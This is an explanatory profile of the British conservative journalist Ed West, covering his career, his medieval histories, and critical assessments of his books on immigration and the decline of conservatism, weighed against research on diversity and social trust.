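# Ed West, British journalist and author: his career, his books and his writing on technology

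## Career from men's magazines to Substack

Ed West is a British journalist and author who writes about politics, history and religion from a conservative point of view. He has been deputy editor of the Catholic Herald and UnHerd, and a columnist for the Daily Telegraph and The Spectator. Since at least early 2022 he has also run Wrong Side of History, a newsletter on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. He now publishes most of his work there. He argued against mass immigration in *The Diversity Illusion* (2013) and wrote about the decline of conservatism in *Small Men on the Wrong Side of History* (2020). He has also written several popular histories. He only occasionally discusses jobs, smartphones and AI.

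### Lads' mags and humour books

West is the son of two journalists, Richard West and Mary Kenny. In an April 2025 Spectator article, he wrote that two books from his teens, Nick Hornby's football memoir *Fever Pitch* and Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, made him want to write. He conceded that he would probably have headed for Grub Street, the old byword for hack writing, even without them.

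West began his career on "lads' mags", British magazines for young men that mixed football, jokes and pictures of women wearing very little. One of them was Nuts, a weekly that IPC launched in 2004. According to the BBC's *R.I.P. Nuts magazine*, it targeted men aged 18 to 30 and sold 300,000 copies an issue at its peak. West was writing for it within weeks of the launch, as he recounted in *Farewell, then, Nuts magazine*, which The Spectator ran in April 2014, when the magazine was about to close.

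By West's account, Nuts was originally meant to be a magazine that young men could leave around the house without embarrassment, and its rules banned nipples. Sales were disappointing, and after about six weeks a marketing expert ran focus groups. He concluded that young men liked looking at breasts and, occasionally, machine guns. He also claimed that a quarter of British men were functionally illiterate, so the typical article should be cut from 400 words to 150. West, who wrote for the magazine, found this more depressing than the first finding, but he concedes that the marketing expert was right. Nuts and its rival Zoo then competed to show more bare breasts, reaching a peak of more than 200 in a single issue.

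Much of the article describes how different the staff were from their readers. The readers were young, white and working-class, while West's colleagues were "nice liberal-lefties" who mostly wanted to be on the Guardian or the Observer. The editor, Phil Hilton, read the Independent and later confessed in it how bad he felt about the magazine, though he made sure no staff mocked the readers in public. West joined the environmental group Friends of the Earth while he worked there. He wrote the article about ten years after the launch, affectionately and to amuse, so it is better evidence that he sees liberal journalists as likeable and faintly appalled by their own readers than of how the magazine worked.

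He ended by claiming that we can learn nothing about society from the demise of Nuts, only something about technology and its effect on print. Figures in *The demise of the lads' mags* (Ponsford, 2014) partly support his claim. Nuts had fallen from 300,000 copies a week in 2005 to 53,342 in the second half of 2013, a drop of 33.5 per cent in the last year, and Zoo was losing readers at almost the same rate. Since both rivals were declining together, the cause was probably in the market they shared. But Ponsford also reports that the Co-op had banned Nuts from its shops in 2013 because of its explicit covers. That looks like a change in public taste, which West's explanation does not account for.

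In the same years West wrote four short humour books. *The Little Book of Asbos* (2005) was named after the antisocial behaviour orders that British courts then imposed on troublemakers. *Don't Mention the World Cup*, *Male Grooming* and *How to Pull Women: The Science of Seduction* followed in 2006. He later called the last "embarrassing".

### The Telegraph, the Catholic Herald and The Spectator

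He made that admission on a blog for the Daily Telegraph, a national daily with a largely conservative readership. He was writing the blog by June 2009 and was also a columnist for the paper. At the Catholic Herald, a London title for Catholic readers, he was deputy editor. He had left both jobs by August 2020, when Elizabeth Oldfield (2020) interviewed him for The Sacred, the podcast of the religious think tank Theos. Her introduction mentioned his work for Nuts, the Herald, the Telegraph and The Spectator. He has also written for the Guardian, the Evening Standard, the i, The Week and Spiked, so not all his outlets have been on the right.

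West's work is easiest to follow in The Spectator, a weekly politics and arts magazine long favoured by conservatives. His posts on its website go back at least to July 2013, when he congratulated the Duke and Duchess of Cambridge on the birth of their first child and sympathised with them for having to face the cameras. In another early post, addressed to the education secretary Michael Gove, he mocks himself, as he still does, recalling that his school lunches were crisps, a chocolate bar and a can of Dr Pepper until he began spending the money on cigarettes.

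In 2018 West covered a wider range of subjects, including a speech on Brexit by Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, and the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. In November he reviewed the British Library's exhibition on the Anglo-Saxon kingdoms. He wrote that historians dislike the phrase "Dark Ages", but that western Europe did suffer a collapse in living standards, literacy, population and trade after about 500 AD. He thought this made the art that survived more striking.

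### The history books

That review came in the middle of a run of popular histories. Between 2017 and 2018 the American publisher Skyhorse brought out five short books by West on medieval England:

- *Saxons vs. Vikings*, on Alfred the Great
- *1066 and Before All That*, on the Norman Conquest
- *1215 and All That*, on King John and Magna Carta
- *England in the Age of Chivalry . . . And Awful Diseases*, on the Hundred Years' War and the Black Death
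- *My Kingdom for a Horse*, on the Wars of the Roses

*Iron, Fire, and Ice*, about the real events behind *Game of Thrones*, followed in 2019. West told Will Jarvis (2021), in *Small Men on the Wrong Side of History with Ed West*, that the short histories were books for young adults. He wrote *The Path of the Martyrs* (2019), about the Frankish leader Charles Martel and the Battle of Tours, because he was curious about where the idea of Europe came from. The books he could find on the eighth-century Franks were Victorian and their language archaic, so he wrote a newer one, first as an e-book. An earlier short work, *The Silence of Our Friends* (2014), is about the plight of Christians in the Middle East.

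West draws on this reading in much of his journalism. A typical column opens with events from several centuries ago and turns to the news a few paragraphs later. During the pandemic, he began an article on the quarrels over Covid with the First Crusade. In 1098, the starving army at Antioch took heart from a poor man who claimed that the Virgin Mary had promised them victory. An article on grooming gangs starts with W. T. Stead, the Victorian editor who pioneered tabloid campaigning.

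West's piece for 29 March shows both the method and its limits. The year was evidently 2017, when Britain gave formal notice on that day that it would leave the European Union. West pointed out that the armies of York and Lancaster met at Towton on the same date in 1461, on what he called the bloodiest day in English history. A faction based in London and funded by the City beat an army from the north and Midlands. Yet the Wars of the Roses hardly affected people who took no part in them, and West cites the historian John Gillingham as saying that direct taxes fell and housebuilding carried on. He titled the piece "History teaches us that Brexit will be okay in the end. Probably." The example supports the modest point that a savage struggle among the powerful can leave ordinary life much as it was. The "Probably" suggests West knew that the example is no guide to what happens to a country's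 trade when it leaves a single market, the subject of most of the economic argument over Brexit.

### UnHerd and the newsletter

By the time Oldfield interviewed him in August 2020, West was deputy editor of UnHerd, an online magazine of essays and comment founded in 2017. UnHerd (2017) gives its purpose as "new and bold thinking in philosophy, politics and culture", for readers who want to hear the herd challenged. West still held the post in June 2021, when he spoke to Jarvis and described his position in the trade much as he had described it at Nuts. He called himself a member of the liberal elite, though a very right-wing one and not very elite. Acquaintances would talk politics in front of him, assuming that everyone present agreed. He also told Jarvis that he often heard privately from people who liked an article but dared not share it on Twitter, for fear of losing their jobs or being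 hated.

A newsletter may suit readers of that kind, since it arrives by email and nobody need know who subscribes. West had started his own, *Wrong Side of History*, by early 2022, when a Spectator podcast on the second anniversary of Brexit introduced him as the man who ran it. The name comes from his 2020 book. In the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory, he says it also refers to his political beliefs being "on a bit of a losing streak".

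Like most publications on Substack, West's newsletter has a free tier and a paid one. He describes them in his introduction for new readers, which an unrelated web page called *Ed west telegraph biography channel* appears to reproduce. Free subscribers receive some posts in full and the opening of every paid one. West compares these samples to the free ten minutes that cable porn channels used to offer. Paying subscribers get everything, including interviews and question-and-answer sessions, and only they may comment. He promises to admit his mistakes, which he says is rare in old-style newspaper commentary. He says he likes the arrangement because Substack gives its writers freedom, and adds that subscribers make it possible.

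According to the same introduction, the newsletter will have three posts a week. The directory Reletter labels it a daily, but its own figures show this is wrong. Reletter counted 598 issues by the middle of 2026, or between two and three a week if the newsletter began around the start of 2022. The four newest posts in its entry were two or three days apart, and all were for paying readers.

Ian Silvera (2024), in *Ed West on history, politics and the media*, wrote in June 2024 that West's Substack newsletter had "tens of thousands of subscribers" and called him one of the most prominent conservative writers in Britain. Silvera did not separate paying subscribers from free ones, and a list of that size could bring in a comfortable living or a modest supplement, depending on how many pay. According to Louise Perry, in *The state of Britain now*, West's most successful post by about the same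 date was "Why Children of Men is really happening", whose title borrows from P. D. James's novel about a world in which no more children are born.

### Articles of 2025 and 2026

West still writes for The Spectator, though it is now a sideline. The magazine's Australian site lists eleven articles by him for the first ten months of 2026, about as many as his newsletter publishes in a month. He described his writing to Amul Pandya, in *Being a low status conservative on the wrong side of history*, as "political-commentary-with-history", and the recent articles fit that description.

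Many of them deal with British politics and the law. In May 2025 West argued that Lucy Connolly, a childminder who had pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred with a post about asylum seekers after the Southport murders, was in prison because of her politics. That November he wrote that the Labour government under Keir Starmer had been bound to fail. He cited a story going round Whitehall in which new ministers asked their officials for ideas about how to run the country, and the officials replied that this was the minister's job. In April 2026 he wrote about Valdo Calocane, the mentally ill man who killed three people in Nottingham in 2023. Calocane had attacked two other people six weeks before the killings, and the police had failed to act.

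Other pieces start from a journey or a book. A trip to New York, where the subway stank of cannabis, led him to propose narcotics licences in November 2025. He opened a January 2026 article against involving children in politics with Simon Schama's history of the French Revolution, which describes small boys in uniform drilling and reciting the Declaration of the Rights of Man. In July he explained, with some admiration, how the Scots use their national identity to get money from rich Americans.

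The newsletter covers a similar range of subjects. In September 2025, West wrote in *Wrong Side of History* about cholera in Dickens's London, the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk and the arrest of the comedy writer Graham Linehan over his tweets (West, 2025). Posts from mid-2026 covered Hungary and bin collections, described there as "the most boring subject in politics".

Seven of West's eleven Spectator articles from 2026 are about immigration, ethnicity or religion. In February he wrote about the Green Party courting Muslim voters in a Manchester by-election, and predicted that by 2050 people would have forgotten that the "green" in its name once referred to the environment. In May he wrote about the Whitechapel murders of 1888, which Londoners blamed on newly arrived Russian Jews, who recognised such rumours as the prelude to a pogrom and went into hiding. In August, in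 an article on what makes someone British, he discussed the Egyptian-born activist Alaa Abd el-Fattah and concluded that if el-Fattah counts as British, "then anyone is British, and no one is".

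## The Diversity Illusion and its case against mass immigration

By then West had been making this case for more than a decade. He set it out at length in *The Diversity Illusion*, which Gibson Square published in April 2013, when he was writing for the Telegraph and The Spectator. He argues in the book that British governments admitted immigrants in unprecedented numbers without asking voters. They did so, he says, because educated people had come to treat diversity as good in itself and anyone who doubted it as a bigot.

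### What Labour believed

*The Diversity Illusion* opens with Gillian Duffy, a Rochdale grandmother who met the prime minister, Gordon Brown, during the 2010 election campaign. She asked him where all the eastern Europeans were "flocking from". Back in his car, with his microphone still on, Brown called her a bigoted woman. West concludes that the poor are far more hostile to immigration than the rich, and that people feel unable to talk about it. He cites a BBC Newsnight poll in which 77 per cent of white British adults felt they could not criticise immigration without being labelled racist.

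The opening is odd because West dislikes argument by anecdote. Later in 2013 he wrote that he puts his head in his hands every time someone cites the runner Mo Farah as an argument for multiculturalism.

West's main source on what Labour ministers wanted is Andrew Neather, a former speechwriter for Tony Blair. In an Evening Standard column of October 2009, Neather wrote that ministers had deliberately opened the country to mass migration from late 2000, partly to "rub the Right's nose in diversity". He had worked on a speech for the immigration minister, Barbara Roche. The published version gave only the economic case, but Neather recalled that earlier drafts included the political aim of making Britain truly multicultural. He said ministers kept quiet about this aim because they feared losing working-class voters.

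This is one man's memory of some drafts, but West soon treats the "conscious plan" as settled fact. He also cites a House of Lords committee, which concluded that Labour's policies had significantly influenced the rise in immigration. That supports his claim about the policies' effect but does not establish the motive, since ministers who only wanted more workers would have produced the same rise.

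His historical argument is stronger. West rejects Roche's description of Britain as "a country of migrants". The Huguenots, French Protestants who fled Louis XIV, numbered between 40,000 and 50,000 over a century, and by his account they were the largest immigrant group, relative to population, between 1066 and 1945. In 2009 the government estimated that 2.3 million migrants had joined the population since 2000.

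West also calls immigration "the most thought about and least talked about subject in British history". That is an exaggeration. *Despite a degree of accommodation to change* (Kaufmann and Harris, 2014) reports that voters had typically ranked immigration among their top two concerns since 2002. In a 2012 YouGov poll that West's publisher uses to advertise the book, 67 per cent said the past decade's immigration had had a negative effect on Britain, while 11 per cent called it a good thing. People evidently told pollsters what they thought, so West's complaint fits politicians better. He describes how the Conservatives raised the subject around the 2001 election and then backed down after the Commission for Racial Equality publicised the names of MPs who would not sign its pledge on language.

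### The costs and the remedy

West argues that mass immigration does harm through a series of social effects, which Smith (2013), a lawyer who had worked in Parliament, laid out in an admiring review for ConservativeHome. He says successive waves of migrants have failed to assimilate. Where religion prevents people from marrying out, groups turn into clans with their own languages and schools. People's networks grow larger but shallower, and they feel less attached to those around them. The state then tries to keep the peace through hate crime laws, positive discrimination and restrictions on speech, and people begin to censor themselves. West writes that a society that needs vigorous laws for its citizens to get along "has already failed".

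West also values free speech for its own sake. In autumn 2013 he proposed an annual Hate Speech Day, arguing that open debate means testing every theory, "even the hateful ones".

West brings the welfare state into his argument through Mrs Duffy, who told Brown she had grown up believing in education, the health service and looking after the vulnerable. He argues that these values came from a national culture and a nation-state, which many people in power had come to see as something only bigots valued. If he is right, people in a country that gives up its common culture may also become less willing to pay for strangers. David Goodhart, a former editor of the liberal magazine Prospect, made a similar argument from the left in *The British Dream*, which came out on the same day. Smith thought Goodhart's was more hard-hitting because he was a heretic attacking his own side.

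West has several answers to the economic case for immigration. Following Neather, he thinks ministers used it in public as a respectable argument because they dared not give their real one. He also says that new arrivals lowered the wages of trade union members in the 2000s while the unions barely spoke out, though he does not say by how much. He distrusts economics in general, and in early 2014 he asked in The Spectator whether any other discipline was as "hyped-up and overrated as economics".

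In *Frightened by foreign bodies*, a review of both books for The Observer, Birrell (2013) took the opposite view of the economics, writing that immigrants tend to be young and pay more to the state than they take out. West could accept this and still object, because the losses that trouble him are social. But he would then need a way to weigh lost trust against tax receipts, and he writes only that the costs "surely outweigh the benefits" as Britain heads for a population in which a quarter belong to a visible ethnic minority.

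Smith reports that West's remedy is for Britain to remember the best of its Christian heritage. Paraphrasing Napoleon, West says that a nation which does not respect its own religion will soon learn to respect someone else's. This is thin, given that West promises in the book's subtitle to show how to set immigration right. He supplied the obvious objection himself a few months later, when he wrote about the Church of England that half the population did not go to church in the mid-19th century and that you would now be lucky to get the other half there at Christmas.

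West does not want to keep everyone out. In the book he calls the UN's asylum treaties unworkable in a world of 6.9 billion people, but the following winter he wrote a Spectator post headlined "Nigel Farage is right – let the Syrians come, but let them stay".

### Does diversity lower trust?

Researchers have tested West's argument about the loosening of social ties more thoroughly than the rest of his case. The American political scientist Robert Putnam published the best-known study in 2007. As *Trust is in the eye of the beholder* describes it, Putnam used a 2000 survey of more than 29,000 people in 41 American communities to compare how far people trusted one another in more and less diverse places. People in the more diverse places had less trust in other ethnic groups and also in their own. Putnam said that people there "hunker down", like a turtle pulling into its shell.

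The fall in trust within groups was surprising, because conflict between groups might be expected to make people trust their own group more. Putnam's result looks more like a general withdrawal from social life, which is close to what West describes. But Putnam did not share West's conclusion. In his abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Robert Putnam on the Negative Effects of Diversity* (2016), he limited the damage to the short run and expected important cultural and economic benefits in the long run.

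*Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov, 2020) pooled 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found a statistically significant overall link between more diversity and less trust. Allowing for other characteristics of people and places generally changed the result only slightly, although some critics had suspected that diversity was standing in for poverty and crime, since diverse neighbourhoods are often deprived.

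So West was right that diversity and lower trust go together. The relationship is statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it could still be small. Most of the studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so they cannot rule out that more and less trusting people choose to live in different places. Dinesen and colleagues also found that the relationship is stronger for trust in neighbours, and when researchers measure diversity close to people's homes. This gives West less support, because his book is about division across a nation, and the evidence is weaker at that scale than at the level of the street.

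Esade's *Would you say that people in your neighbourhood can be trusted?* summarises British research by the psychologist Katharina Schmid and her colleagues, who also found that people in more diverse areas trusted their neighbours less. But they found no evidence that living in such areas made people feel more threatened or more prejudiced. People who already felt threatened trusted their neighbours less when those neighbours were more ethnically diverse, and working-class people were more likely to feel threatened. West had noticed the same class divide in Rochdale, but he blames immigration for it, while Schmid's team point to social and economic insecurity.

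*Humans adapt to social diversity over time* (2019) drew on 22 years of data on religious diversity, covering more than 100 countries according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Societies take four to eight years to adjust to religious diversity*. When diversity increased, people at first reported a lower quality of life because they trusted others less, but contact between groups later offset this loss. Kaufmann and Harris found something similar in England, where white residents of diverse areas got used to the change within a decade, provided it slowed down.

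This is a problem for West if he means that diversity does permanent damage. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that Britain changed too fast, because a country where diversity rises every year may never get a decade of stability. Kaufmann and Harris concluded that the pace of change drives opposition to immigration, and advised the government to avoid sudden shifts in places with little experience of diversity.

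*Predictors of Volunteering Rates in the Local Authority Districts (LADs) of England*, a paper from February 2026, reports that researchers have found the link between diversity and low trust in both Britain and the United States, but that it is more likely to appear in countries that are more preoccupied with immigration. Perhaps the dispute over immigration itself causes some of the distrust, in which case the open argument West calls for could add to it.

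### White liberals and whiter areas

In November 2013 West cited research that seemed to show that liberals did not believe their own case. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann had studied where people move, in a project with the think tank Demos. West's article *When it comes to diversity, most of us vote with our feet* reported that 61 per cent of white people who were "very comfortable" with mixed marriages had moved to whiter areas, against 64 per cent of those who were "fairly uncomfortable". West acknowledged that people give other reasons for moving, such as space, schools and housing, but he accepted these only "up to a point". He thought many moves were largely about living among "people like us", who tend to come from similar backgrounds.

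Kaufmann explained that this came from a YouGov survey of about 1,700 white British people, only about 200 of whom had moved to a more or less diverse ward in the previous ten years. Even if those 200 had been split equally between West's two groups, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 13 percentage points either way, so a three-point gap is no evidence of a difference. That fits West's claim that the groups behave alike, but a survey this small could easily have missed a real difference.

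Demos' *New research reveals rise of ‘comfort-zone segregation’* (2013) reported from the same poll that 33 per cent of people who were "fairly comfortable" with mixed marriages had moved somewhere more diverse, compared with 36 per cent of those who were "fairly uncomfortable". The press release also said that racism and discomfort were not the reasons white people were leaving diverse areas.

Larger studies have since supported West's account of how people behave. In *White Flight from Immigration?*, Kaufmann (2023) found that white British people move to less diverse neighbourhoods than minorities do, even after allowing for social and economic differences, and that supporters and opponents of immigration do so at similar rates. He reported in City Journal that, among 123,000 people who moved between the 2001 and 2011 censuses, white people leaving the most diverse wards went on average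 to places where 13 per cent of residents belonged to minorities. For minority movers from the same wards, the figure was between 27 and 43 per cent. In a separate survey, white Remain voters were more likely than white Leave voters to move out of diverse areas.

The motive for these moves is harder to establish. If dislike of diversity drove them, the people who disliked it most should have moved most, and they did not. Kaufmann's explanation is that white people over 30 are drawn to places that happen to be white, much as their friends and families are. His chapter in Goodhart's *Mapping Integration* (2014) reports that London lost 13.4 per cent of its white British population, net, to the rest of England and Wales in the 2000s, compared with nearly 15 per cent in the 1970s. The city was 86 per cent white British at the start of the 1970s, so diversity can hardly have driven most of the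 earlier exodus.

Kaufmann accepts that white liberals may be just as averse to diversity as conservatives but not admit it in surveys. West clearly suspects this, though data on where people move cannot show whether it is true. West's phrase about "people like us" is close to Kaufmann's idea of attraction, but the verb "flee" in West's first sentence is much stronger than the evidence supports.

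### Reviews and later editions

Peter Oborne reviewed the book in the Daily Telegraph on 15 April 2013. He called West one of the most interesting political writers of the rising generation, who "delights in destroying liberal pieties", but thought that at its worst the book could read as "an anti-Islamic rant". Smith had no such objection, but also noticed West's particular interest in Islam and in the growth of Britain's Muslim population, which rose by almost 75 per cent in the decade to 2009. Oborne's criticism applies to the book's argument as well as its tone, because if the trouble lies mainly with Islam, West has a much weaker case against immigrants from Poland or the Caribbean.

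Birrell was far harsher. He found West's book more "breezily written" than Goodhart's but even more flawed. He cited several claims as examples of what he saw as a sweeping approach to facts, including that most Tory voters still agree with Enoch Powell, whose "rivers of blood" speech of 1968 attacked immigration, and that dealing with white liberal academics radicalises young Muslims. He did not rebut these claims, but he did dispute West's use of three London boroughs as evidence that diversity undermines education. He wrote that London's schools had improved so much during ten years of record immigration that children in the capital's poorest boroughs now did better than the average pupil elsewhere. He also dismissed as "wilful blindness" West's claim that immigration had brought little innovation apart from food.

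Birrell's best point is the one about schools. Immigration may have made teaching harder, but it did not stop the schools from improving. His closing remark about "misanthropes who live in fear of their country" was less fair. West seems not to have answered either reviewer in print.

Other newspapers were more favourable, and the Sunday Times listed the book among its political books of the year. The blurb for the 2018 edition of *The Diversity Illusion* quotes Oborne's praise but omits his complaint about Islam, and it quotes only the word "Polemic" from The Observer's review.

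That edition was advertised as having "the latest data on immigration", but the blurb still accused governments of both parties of mismanaging it for 50 years. A Hungarian translation, West (2021), went on sale with the same polls from 2002 and 2012 as the original. Gibson Square reissued *The Diversity Illusion* in English in September 2024. West does not appear to have revised the argument, and his 2026 Spectator articles suggest he still believes it.

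## Small Men on the Wrong Side of History and the decline of conservatism

In *The Diversity Illusion*, West complained that educated people treated anyone who doubted the value of diversity as a bigot. Seven years later, he extended the complaint to conservatism as a whole in *Small Men on the Wrong Side of History* (Constable, March 2020). He argues that progressives have won over the people who decide what is respectable, and that Conservative election victories will do little to change this. The timing was odd, since Boris Johnson had just won a large majority, Britain had left the European Union in January and Donald Trump was in the White House.

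### The book and its titles

*Small Men* mixes memoir with the history of conservative thought, an attack on Rousseau and a good deal of social science. West describes turning into his father, a socialist in his youth who became so reactionary that he spoiled his ballot papers because he disapproved of democracy. Christopher Snowdon, who reviewed the book for The Critic, called it a serious book "masquerading as a lighthearted polemic" in a 2020 post on his blog, Velvet Glove, Iron Fist.

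The book takes its title from Barack Obama's description of al-Qaeda, whom West calls "another group of guys not entirely comfortable with the modern world". The subtitle, *The Decline, Fall and Unlikely Return of Conservatism*, echoes Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire, but West has no plan for the return. According to City Journal's *Sitting Out the Second Reformation*, he advises conservatives to retreat from politics for now and pictures them one day "emerging out of our caves when conditions are more favorable".

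Hachette published the paperback in 2021 under a new title, *Tory Boy*. A Tory boy is a stock figure of British comedy, a priggish young Conservative, and Little, Brown now presents the book as the story of how West became one after a childhood of political pamphlets at bedtime and holidays in East Germany. The original synopsis, which Blackwell's reproduces, gives a better idea of the argument. It compares conservatives to the pagans and Catholics of earlier centuries, who were also on the losing side.

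### A second Reformation

West mainly compares conservatives to England's Catholics in the century after the Reformation, who dwindled into a provincial, often poorly educated minority led by a few old aristocratic families. He thinks conservatives are going the same way, and that the struggle will be long, boring and bad for the sanity of both sides.

In West's account, progressive ideas first win over people of high status, whom the Catholic Herald's review of *Small Men* lists as actors, musicians, novelists, playwrights and television presenters. Other people then adopt the ideas because they signal education and good character, while conservative opinions can lose you friends. Many conservatives keep quiet, and those who keep talking tend to be cranks and loudmouths who put off everyone else. West contrasts George Clooney with the conservative's novelty socks and middle-aged slippers.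 He cringes at many of the people who agree with him, and his colleagues at UnHerd quoted Snowdon's summary that conservatives have the best pitch but the worst sales people.

This would explain how a party can keep winning elections and still lose ground, since some people's opinions carry more weight than others' even though their votes count the same. The Conservatives were once the party of the influential rich. Reviewing *Small Men* for the Kirk Center, an American conservative institute, Turner summarises the argument that the party now relies more on older people, poorer suburbs and left-behind towns, while the left consolidates its hold on the big cities and the institutions that set the agenda.

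Part of West's evidence is a list of those institutions. Tobias Phibbs, in the Washington Examiner's *The losing end*, gives it as the broadcasters, the judges, the education system, the churches and the Conservative Party itself. Snowdon's version adds technology companies, charities, theatres and quangos (public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers). The rest of his evidence is his experience of north London dinner parties with people from publishing and charities who, he guesses, consider his views "almost insane".

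West is convincing about who holds which opinions, though north London is not a fair sample of Britain. His comparison with the Reformation is weaker. Elizabeth I's government fined Catholics for missing church, kept them out of public office and executed their priests, so they had much more to fear than a loss of status. By 2020, Conservatives had been in government for ten years. Perhaps status is more powerful than office, as West believes, or perhaps the Conservatives never tried very hard. West leaned towards the second explanation in 2024, when he wrote that Britain had drifted away from conservatism throughout 14 years of Tory-led government, and that the government had in many ways caused this.

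### Universities, religion and personality

Universities matter to West because they train the people who go on to run other institutions. He notes that academics are overwhelmingly progressive, but Hannam (2020), in *How conservatives lost the culture war*, a review for Spiked, credits him with avoiding the popular story of a "Cultural Marxist" plot to infiltrate universities. Hannam thinks students don't simply absorb their teachers' views, though teachers do influence them, especially in history and English literature. West also blames his fellow conservatives. They have not replaced thinkers such as Michael Oakeshott and Roger Scruton, so students may never hear anyone make the conservative case well.

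West calls progressivism "a heresy of Christianity", a faith that has kept the urge to convert people but lost the self-doubt from which religious tolerance grew. According to the Catholic Herald, he also thinks the First World War shattered Europe's old Christian civilisation, and the Second tainted patriotism and social order by association with fascism. He returned to the subject in a 2026 article, which opens by claiming that Hitler has replaced Jesus as the most potent moral figure in the West.

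West was brought up a Catholic, on the side that lost the first Reformation. In the Theos interview, he discussed that upbringing with Oldfield and explained why he thinks society is becoming more progressive. If he is right that progressivism works like a religion, its followers are unlikely to give it up just because they lose an election.

West uses personality to explain why conservatives are so bad at winning people over. Psychologists often describe people by five broad traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In Turner's account of the findings, conservatives score higher only on conscientiousness. That might help explain why there are more progressives in the theatre, but it cannot explain a decline unless personalities have changed, and nothing in the reviews suggests that West shows this. Phibbs noticed the same difficulty,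 since West cites research that left-wingers are inherently more creative but says elsewhere that the left began to capture the arts only in the 19th century.

The forecast depends most on generational change. Women are becoming less conservative, according to Turner, and young people no longer move right as they age. If that continues, conservatives will lose because older voters die. But some of the polling West cites points the other way. Hannam mentions an American poll that put the Republicans 11 points ahead among white millennials, and a rise in the number of postgraduates with consistently conservative views. He suggests that identity politics looks more popular than it is because its supporters frighten others into silence. West's own experience supports this, since some of his admirers were afraid to share his articles. This is a serious problem for his forecast, because a consensus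 that rests partly on fear could collapse much faster than a religion.

### What reviewers made of it

The publisher hoped *Small Men* would be the rare conservative book that someone on the left would enjoy. Most of the substantial reviews came from the right, but Phibbs, who had arrived at university steeped in Marx and Bakunin, did enjoy it and agreed that liberals dominate British culture. He mainly objected that West relies too much on psychological studies that sort everyone into left and right. This leaves little room for people who are left-wing about money and conservative about culture, even though West had contributed an essay to a 2015 book on Blue Labour, the movement that combines the two. In that essay he wrote that the rich had won both the culture war and the economic one. Phibbs thought politics across the world was moving towards this combination of views and that West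 was only watching it happen.

Turner writes from the traditionalist right and thought West too choosy about his allies. He attributed West's sense of resignation to "private diffidence" and argued that liberalism was already decaying because liberals had long listened only to one another. Where conservatives were not up to the job, he expected new parties with more determined leaders to replace them.

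City Journal's reviewer found the book repetitive but was glad it did not end with a ten-point plan. Phibbs and Turner made the stronger case. West advises conservatives to withdraw because he is sure they will lose, but if he is wrong, following his advice would help cause their defeat.

### Trump's return

In 2014 Steve Bannon, who then ran the American website Breitbart, interviewed West for a job by phone. Bannon was on the right but did not expect to lose, and he talked about crushing enemies and getting an outsider to run for president. Phibbs says West seems slightly frightened of him in the book. In 2016 Bannon helped to run Trump's winning campaign.

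West never admired Trump, but for years he treated him as a joke and somebody else's problem. During the 2024 campaign he called Trump arguably the most unsuitable candidate of any major Western party in living memory, and the funniest politician in decades. Trump won by 49.8 per cent to 48.3, and his party took both houses of Congress, which has become increasingly rare (Claremont Review of Books, 2025). At about the same time West published an article headlined "Why Britain should actually woo Trump".

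West changed his mind about Trump in the spring of 2025, when share prices were plunging and Trump was threatening fellow members of Nato. In The Spectator's *Trump is going to give us a thousand years of woke*, he wrote that the second term had been much worse than the first and that "all the hysterics have been proved correct". He was most alarmed that Trump's critics had gone quiet. In the first term, companies such as Nike and Airbnb had competed to denounce Trump, which they would hardly have done under a real dictator, but West had heard at first hand that they now feared punishment. He still rejected the comparison with Hitler and thought Trump was more like a Caesar, who uses democracy to make himself an emperor.

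He stuck to his forecast, though. He called Trump "the Julian the Apostate of our time", after the fourth-century Roman emperor who tried to restore paganism and failed. West expects the reaction against Trump to entrench progressivism for a very long time. *Small Men* argued that conservatives could win elections without halting their decline, and he now thinks that winning with the wrong leader will speed it up.

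Some of this has happened. In Ipsos' *Political Pulse* (2026), a November poll, 12 per cent of British adults had a favourable view of Trump and 74 per cent an unfavourable one. The Republicans did badly in that month's midterm elections, and in *16 things that will definitely now happen on the British right*, Elledge (2026) expected this to hurt Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. But the president's party usually loses seats at the midterms, so this result is poor evidence of a backlash lasting generations.

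The companies' silence also weakens the argument of *Small Men*. If progressivism had become a religion for the people at the top, more of them would presumably have defended it when doing so was risky. West accepts that their earlier protests were "self-interested and performative". In 2024 he had also conceded that the "Great Awokening", the surge of progressive activism over race and gender, would probably not have happened without Twitter. He took Elon Musk, who bought the site in 2022, as proof that one person can change the course of history, which would mean that the defeat of conservatism was never inevitable.

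### Labour and Reform

The British general election of July 2024 seemed at first to prove West right. According to Royal Holloway's *2024 General Election and the Rise of Reform UK* (2025), the Conservatives fell to 121 seats, the worst result in their history. Labour won a landslide, although its share of the vote rose by only two percentage points. West expected the new government to damage the country but stay in power by rewarding enough voters.

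He withdrew that prediction in *Starmerism was always doomed to fail* (The Spectator Australia, November 2025), when Labour was polling in the teens. "Luckily, I was too pessimistic," he wrote, adding that things were even worse than he had expected. He blamed Keir Starmer's character and the quality of his MPs. A third of the new MPs came from charities, and West thought they had spent their lives expressing popular opinions and could not bear to do unpopular things, such as cutting £5 billion from the welfare budget.

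He also thought the ideas behind the government were failing. He wrote that a consensus dies when "a vanguard of intellectuals" sees that nothing will improve until people discard their comfortable assumptions, and he believed Britain was close to such a change. As in *Small Men*, he assumes that an educated minority leads and everyone else follows. His biggest departure from the book is that he now thinks this minority might move towards his views.

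Starmer was on his way out by June 2026, after less time in office than any previous Labour prime minister, as UnHerd pointed out. Labour has since recovered somewhat under Andy Burnham, whom 41 per cent of people in the Ipsos poll viewed favourably and 34 per cent unfavourably. YouGov's *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026* (2026) put the party in first place, on 25 per cent. This suggests Starmer was a large part of Labour's trouble, though new prime ministers are often popular for a while.

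Turner's prediction of new parties looks better than West's advice to retreat. Reform won 677 council seats in May 2025, according to the Nuffield Politics Research Centre's *An end to two-party politics or its reinvention?*. The Hoover Institution reports that Reform won more seats than any other party in the English local elections a year later. In *Small Men*, West described the kind of places where such a party might do well, but he seems to have paid Reform less attention than its rivals. In his article on Starmer, he writes that Labour is losing graduates to the Greens and losing Muslim voters to a movement of their own, but he doesn't mention Reform.

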